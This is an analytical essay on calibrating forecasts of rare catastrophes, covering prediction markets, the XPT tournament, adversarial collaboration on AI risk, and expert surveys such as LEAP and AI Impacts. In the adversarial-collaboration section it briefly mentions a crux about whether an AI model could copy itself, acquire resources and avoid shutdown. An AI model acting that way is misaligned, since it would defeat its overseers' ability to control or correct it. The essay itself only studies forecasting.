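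The pooled figures are the most useful for judging whether small prices are calibrated. Buyers lost an average of 0.23 cents per contract, or 19.35% of the money they spent, which implies an average price of about 1.2 cents. Just under 1% of these purchases paid out. The 95% interval is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 1.3%, so the average price was probably within a factor of two of the true rate. This is much better than many of the expert estimates in earlier sections. However, the average covers prices from a fraction of a cent to almost 10 cents, so large errors in opposite directions could partly cancel. Most of the contracts also concerned sports or cryptocurrency prices, for which traders have plenty of precedents.

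The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency. Cheap political contracts lost 16% when each contract counted equally and 46% when pooled. Cheap sports contracts made money by both methods, although chance could explain the gains. Technology contracts lost around 20% by both methods. None of these subjects includes a large set of unprecedented disasters, so the results don't show how to correct the estimated probability of such a disaster.

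### Why prices near zero can stay too high

Traders have little reason to bet against an overpriced contract when its price is near zero, even though in theory such bets would correct the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens within a year, its price is 1 cent, and every trader knows that the true chance is 0.1%. Betting against the disaster means paying 99 cents for an expected 99.9 cents, a gain of 0.9% for locking up the money for a year, when a savings account might pay 4%.

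Let q be the true probability, r the yearly interest rate and t the number of years until the deadline. If the platform pays no interest on the stake, betting against the event is worse than saving whenever the price is below

1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^t

If the true chance is 0.1% and the interest rate is 4%, this threshold is 0.4 cents for a contract that ends in a month, 3.9 cents for one year, and 33 cents for ten years. The price won't necessarily rise that high, because someone has to be willing to buy. But if enough people enjoy a gamble or think a disaster is likely, more careful traders have no financial reason to bring the price back down. The price in a ten-year market on a rare catastrophe could therefore be hundreds of times too high without any trader making a financial mistake.

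Fees add to the problem, since a trader pays them whichever side she takes, and a gain of 0.9 cents leaves little to cover them. Kalshi's rules also limit contract prices to between 1 and 99 cents, so no price there can represent a probability below 1%.

Some buyers like long odds. A person who pays 1 cent for a small chance of a dollar may know it is a bad bet and enjoy it, as people do with lottery tickets. Others may overestimate the chance. The price looks the same in both cases, so an analyst can't infer from it what the buyers believe.

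Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's results are evidence against any one of these being a full explanation of the losses on cheap contracts. These contracts lost money even in markets without reported fees. The losses were no smaller in events where Polymarket let traders use the same deposit for several contracts, which ties up less of their money. Experienced accounts lost money too. The tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying cheap contracts made about 27% of the next month's cheap purchases, but their returns were similar to those of other accounts, so a fixed group of especially bad gamblers doesn't explain the losses either.

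Forecasts in weather markets can be checked almost immediately. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Two days ahead, cheap contracts were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. They calculated that a trader who bet $10 against every cheap contract in a later month, 11,924 bets in all, would have won 97.8% of the bets but lost $153 before fees, because the few large losses exceeded the many small gains. The error was too small or too unstable to profit from, even though temperature is easy to measure and the markets covered a daily event.

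A market on human extinction would be harder still to interpret. A trader who bets on extinction can't collect her winnings, so she would buy only if she hoped to sell to someone else at a higher price first. If nobody buys for that reason, the price will fall to its minimum, whatever the traders think the probability is.

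## Tournaments and panels on catastrophic risk

Neither betting nor waiting for the outcome works for human extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute needed another way to reward the people it invited to the XPT. In 2022, Karger and colleagues had proposed rewarding forecasters for how well they predict both events and each other's judgments.

### How the XPT worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction by AI, so there can't have been only 80.) Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. The institute contacted research groups and companies, and also advertised openly. The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion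 Tournament*, asked applicants to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Analysts then chose experts based on their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Karger described the four stages in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million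 words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

The institute could reward accuracy on questions with deadlines up to 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. Those whose predictions came closest scored best. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the right one.

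Scoring people on how well they predict others' answers gives them a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve in their lifetimes, but it doesn't penalize mistakes that everyone shares or directly reward dissenters for their own estimates. If an AI expert believes the risk is 3% and expects superforecasters to answer 0.4%, she should predict 0.4% for them. Her score depends on how well she understands their view, so it would be the same if her own estimate were 30%.

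The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. AI experts in the top fifth of their group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

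The superforecasters' better reciprocal scores are weak evidence for the lower estimates. They outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. People with unusual views who assume that others agree with them will get poor reciprocal scores, even if their views are correct.

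### What the groups estimated

The table gives the final medians for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts are specialists in the given risk for AI and nuclear war, and all the experts in the tournament for all causes together.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
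| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

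The two sides agreed about the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts. Their estimate of 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, can be compared with a base rate, since it is about half the rate at which typical mammal species die out over the same period. Before the tournament, Karger had thought that experts might give higher numbers for everything, and he takes the agreement as evidence that they don't. That is reasonable, but none of the five groups of experts specialized in asteroids or volcanoes. Both sides may have looked up the same published figures, in which case their agreement doesn't show that they can estimate very small probabilities themselves.

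Superforecasters also made fine distinctions where they had nothing to look up. Their median for extinction by AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The 2030 figure, 1 in a million, is far below any probability at which researchers have tested superforecasters' calibration. Their medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. Tversky and Koehler's experiments would lead us to expect the separate causes to add up to more than the total, though a group's medians don't have to add up and there are other possible causes of extinction.

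The experts initially put the probability of extinction by AI at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 during the tournament, but the ratio of the two estimates fell only from 12 to 8. Karger doesn't put much weight on this change, because the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters' arguments.

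Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they faced little risk of an embarrassing result on questions about the distant future. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation, but the pattern would be the same if these proponents sincerely believed that the danger was several decades away.

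Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace all human labor arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1%, up from 0.225% in their earlier forecasts of extinction by AI, and the experts gave 6%, up from 2%. The experts' estimate was then 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times. This comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause. The two groups also disagreed about how such AI would affect the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

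Clancy (2023) uses the XPT forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* to study whether faster science does more good than harm. He calls them the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though he adds that they aren't necessarily correct. His results depend heavily on which group's forecasts he uses. Karger recommends that decision-makers try both groups' forecasts in such cases and remain uncertain if the conclusion changes. He also warns that the truth may not lie between the two groups' forecasts.

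The forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More recent estimates come from surveys, including LEAP, the institute's own panel.

### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, presumably counting each deadline separately. On questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

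Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
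| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results aren't independent, because AI systems improving faster than expected would raise all of them together. If they were independent, they would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a factor of 3.7. The experts were clearly closer on AI progress, but the strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

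The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts in both fields expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have known more about their subject, but the results would be the same if specialists generally expect rapid progress in their own field.

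Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore a poor guide to how well they would predict catastrophes, since a rule that always predicts no change has a good record until a catastrophe happens.

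### What 38 questions could detect

The institute wanted to learn whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and concern were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.21, so a strong relationship between people's scores and their views on risk would probably have shown up. A strong relationship between their skill and those views could still have gone unnoticed, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck. Suppose the correlation between skill and views on risk is 0.4, and luck accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and views would then be 0.4 × √0.2, or about 0.18. A study of all 169 participants would miss a correlation of that size about a third of the time, and one of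 the 29 AI experts alone would miss it about 85% of the time.

The 38 questions also covered only a few subjects, mainly AI, clean energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. Forecasters who misjudged the pace of AI got several questions wrong for the same reason, so the questions provided fewer than 38 independent tests of skill.

A larger set of similar questions might not have helped, because people who disagreed about extinction gave similar short-run forecasts. Before the questions resolved, Karger and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median forecasts were far apart on hardly any short-run questions. If both groups make the same forecast, the outcome can't show which group is more accurate.

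The questions were even less suited to testing very small probabilities. If a forecaster had given all 38 events a 0.1% chance when the true chance was 1%, there would still have been a 68% chance that none of them happened.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups' forecasts differ more clearly on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't.

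### Complaints about the XPT

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about extinction by AI before. He doubted that they could absorb these arguments in two months while also discussing dozens of other questions.

Some participants were harsher. One wrote that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, which he found barely better than ordinary internet conversation. He believed the organizers had counted him as a superforecaster although he had no forecasting record, and he said one teammate thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another participant remembered people giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who expected fewer than 100 more humans ever to live. A superforecaster complained that the organizers had asked everyone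 to work on at least 15 questions instead of concentrating on the main points of disagreement. He thought the discussions achieved little after the first couple of weeks, though they continued for nearly three months.

These are the memories of a few of the 169 participants. Another participant disagreed, saying the best discussions came in the later stages. The man who thought he had been counted as a superforecaster may have been mistaken, since the institute describes its superforecasters as people Tetlock's earlier research had identified.

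A few careless answers would not have changed the medians much. If a tenth of the forecasters had given absurdly high numbers, the median would have moved from the 50th to the 56th percentile of the careful answers. Copying is a more serious problem. Karger recalls an expert who based his forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Some of the 29 experts behind the 3% median may therefore have been adjusting the same few published numbers. If so, the median reflects far fewer than 29 independent judgments.

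### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together a smaller group, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, to work together to find the source of their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

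Participants who were skeptical of AI risk and participants who were concerned about it estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion didn't account for all of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

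The final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, but the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so this gap doesn't measure how much experts and superforecasters differ in general. The project is more useful as a test of Alexander's explanation. Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. His answer is better supported for the skeptics than for the concerned group, who spent less than half as long on the project.

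The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

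The expected effect is small partly because skeptics gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. A "yes" would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower it after a "no", but only to (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%)/0.99, or about 0.09%. The question still shows what kind of evidence would matter to skeptics, who were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behavior.

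Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with skeptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the skeptics' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, skeptics gave a 30% chance that one would occur and the concerned group 40%.

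This agreement may be weaker than it looks. A constant yearly risk totalling 30% over a thousand years would mean about a 2.7% chance by 2100, more than 20 times the skeptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by that date. The two answers can be consistent, because the longer question included less severe outcomes and the risk may grow over time. But people have even less experience judging risks over a thousand years than over 80, and several participants stressed that they weren't confident about such distant forecasts.

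The groups also started from different reference classes. Skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group began with cases in which species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and events before 2030 are unlikely to show which one fits AI better.

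For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to respond to new information. Relying on peers in this way is sensible for each person, but it makes agreement among many experts in one community weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

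### A forecast about biological risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how this chance would change if AI language models acquired certain abilities.

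The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several milestones, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The institute reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* that models matched the virologists earlier than most of the experts or superforecasters had expected.

This outcome tests what the participants believed about AI progress. It doesn't test either estimate of the epidemic risk. Suppose an expert had thought there was a 10% chance that models would reach the milestones by 2028, and that the epidemic risk would be 1.5% if they did and 0.17% if they didn't. Her overall estimate would be

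0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

If models then reach all the milestones, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%. She learns that her 10% was probably too low, but not whether 1.5% is right. The true risk given those abilities could be 0.2% or 5%. Matching the virologists was only one of the milestones, so reaching it alone would not necessarily justify the full increase.

Waiting for an epidemic is a slow way to check the estimates. One year without such an epidemic favors a risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only about 1.01. Even if the true risk were 1.5% every year, it would take 199 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

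The Forecasting Research Institute then tested forecasts more directly related to the danger. In August 2025, Active Site approached the institute about a randomized trial of whether access to language models improves people's practical laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

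The virology test gave the experts a reason to raise their estimates, while the laboratory trial led most forecasters to lower theirs. A model that does well on written problems may not be much help to someone in a laboratory, so forecasters who treat the test as a sign of danger could overestimate the risk. The participants also thought practical skill was only part of what an attacker needs. They would expect the likelihood of an outbreak only to double if a future trial found that language models made people five times as successful in the laboratory.

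The forecasters' estimates moved much closer together once they had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. The XPT's participants had also seen each other's forecasts but converged little, so the new data may have made the difference. But researchers can't tell from this whether the estimates became more accurate, since the trial measured laboratory skill and forecasters still had to judge how likely that skill was to lead to an epidemic.

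## What AI researchers estimate, and how stable the numbers are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the XPT, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025 with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and people who work on AI policy. In the ninth round, held in May and June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

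The experts' answers depended on how fast AI improves. Assuming AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, their median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 people on 24 types of AI risk, from fraud to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

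The estimates that reach the public mostly come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, supported Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include many outcomes that people would survive, so the two estimates don't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger.

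The table also includes a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% (medians) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
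| MIT panel of 272 experts, 2026 | Catastrophic harm from one type of AI risk | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 types (means) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 5% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

Estimates from other well-known researchers vary even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who joined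 OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents this as support for the extinction warning, but people could lose control of AI and still survive.

Some surveys don't collect probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace. Concern may have grown, but the two questions are different. A researcher who favors a slowdown might think the risk is 50%, or might think it is 1% and consider that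 far too high.

### Whether the surveys agree

A broad event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes, so we can roughly check different surveys against each other. For example, we can compare LEAP's question about smaller disasters with the MIT panel.

LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the experts thought there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The MIT panel's estimates cover roughly the same years but are for events with a million deaths instead of 50, so they should be lower. But according to a chart that Scribner reproduces, the panel gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone, and 21% to catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons.

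The gap is probably larger than that, because any one of the 24 risks could cause a catastrophe. If 18 of them each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they always occurred together and 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent. The 85% is probably too high because many of the risks overlap. For example, competition between companies could lead to the release of dangerous systems. But even if the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no lower than the panel's highest estimate for a single risk, 21.5%, which is above LEAP's 16%.

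This may be partly because the MIT panel could count harms that LEAP left out, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. It could also count damage that builds up slowly, whereas LEAP asked about an event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. An expert who blamed AI for most of these losses could expect "catastrophic" harm from fraud without expecting any single disaster.

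The response format probably raised the MIT estimates too. For each risk, the experts divided 100% between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The bias toward an equal share would pull their answers toward 20%. At the strength in the earlier example about lists (γ = 0.5), someone who believed catastrophic harm had a 5% chance would report about 10%. The 21.5% estimate is suspiciously close to an equal share, but nobody has measured this bias in the MIT panel.

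MIT also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians. The MIT experts had to assume that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks. When they instead assumed practical, affordable safeguards, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). The panel's real expectation presumably lies between the two sets of answers.

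The two surveys differ in too many ways to prove that anyone's estimates were incoherent, but they show that "experts give AI catastrophe a 10% chance" means little until we know what counts as a catastrophe.

LEAP and the XPT used nearly the same definition, so the definition matters less when comparing them. The XPT's AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and LEAP's experts put it at 5%. AI advanced very quickly between the two surveys, which might have been expected to raise the estimate. The fall probably has more to do with who answered. LEAP included economists and policy specialists alongside computer scientists, whereas many of the XPT's experts had links to a movement especially concerned about such risks. The XPT's sample was also small. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the XPT AI experts' median of 3% for extinction,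 so another 29 experts from the same pool could easily have given a median several times higher or lower.

Hubinger's estimate is much further from LEAP's. He puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, while LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a far less deadly event by 2050 at 2%, or 5% if AI progresses rapidly. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least twice the median expert's highest, even though it is for a worse event and a shorter period.

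### What the wording changes

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it randomly assigned respondents to one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause it, 10% for the probability that it would result from "human inability to control" advanced AI, and 5% for the probability that AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

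The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its answer should not be higher. It may have seemed more likely because it mentions a specific cause, as in Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death. But the difference between 5% and 10% exaggerates how much the answers changed. People tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one to the next. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from 47% on the first question to 51% on the second, which doubled the median because it crossed 50%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but chance is a less likely explanation because the 2022 survey had the same two medians.

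Rounding can also make opinion look more stable than it is. Every respondent also answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers found a median of 2%. Estimates between 2% and 10% are still fairly close together compared with estimates of very small probabilities, where changing the format has moved answers by factors of thousands.

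Nobody has yet asked these researchers for estimates in the "1 in X" format, which dramatically lowered the public's estimates. In *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think that the researchers do mean 5%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if only those near 5% had meant something tiny. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are good arguments against a simple rounding error, but they don't rule out that some respondents had no clear number in mind, picked 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", and would have picked 1 in 1,000 if the survey had offered it.

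Wording affects dates more. The 2023 survey asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The answer format also affected the dates for tasks. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% implied that it was 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years implied that it was 34 years away.

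That gap is larger than the change that got the most attention, a 13-year shift in the date for tasks between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. But a reader who wants the date itself has to decide which format to trust. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts also make choices when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves.

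### A vote share that looked like a probability

LEAP had a different problem in 2025. Its experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. On average, they predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

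The 23% is a forecast of a vote share, not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to disagree and vote for "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 23%, although the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible. The panel would also be choosing the closest of three descriptions, so "rapid" could win without everything in its description having come true. Readers pointed out these problems online, and in November 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

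The correction matters for the catastrophe estimates. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' overall estimate for 2050 would satisfy

2% = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1%

where w is the probability of rapid progress. This gives w = 25%. The estimates for 2030 imply 24%, and those for 2100 imply 37.5%. Medians don't have to combine this neatly, and there is also a moderate scenario, so the three answers are reasonably consistent. It would be easy to cite the 23% from 2025 as confirmation, but the agreement is a coincidence between two different quantities.

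The medians also don't show how unsure the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, across all questions in the first three rounds, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So when the median is 5%, some experts hold very different views, and many are not confident in their own number.

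### Researchers' record on AI progress

Forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored yet, but some forecasts about AI's abilities can. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about 39 tasks, and the combined forecast gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Mathematics was among the slowest subjects. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, which puts the 50% date for solving such a problem at about 2043 or later.

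In 2025 LEAP asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously difficult problems in mathematics. Its question was broader because it also counted a solution that AI had substantially assisted. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. A solution by 2040 would favor the optimists' forecasts over the pessimists' by a factor of at least 2.7, while no solution by then would favor the pessimists' by a factor of at least 3.7. Either outcome alone would be weak evidence of how well calibrated each group is.

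The XPT's experts expected slower progress in competition mathematics than occurred, so the AI Impacts date for harder mathematics may also be too late. But forecasters don't always err in this direction. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from the project's 2025 survey was about right on AI tests, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The survey's respondents expected human-level AI fairly soon, which may have helped them forecast the test results.

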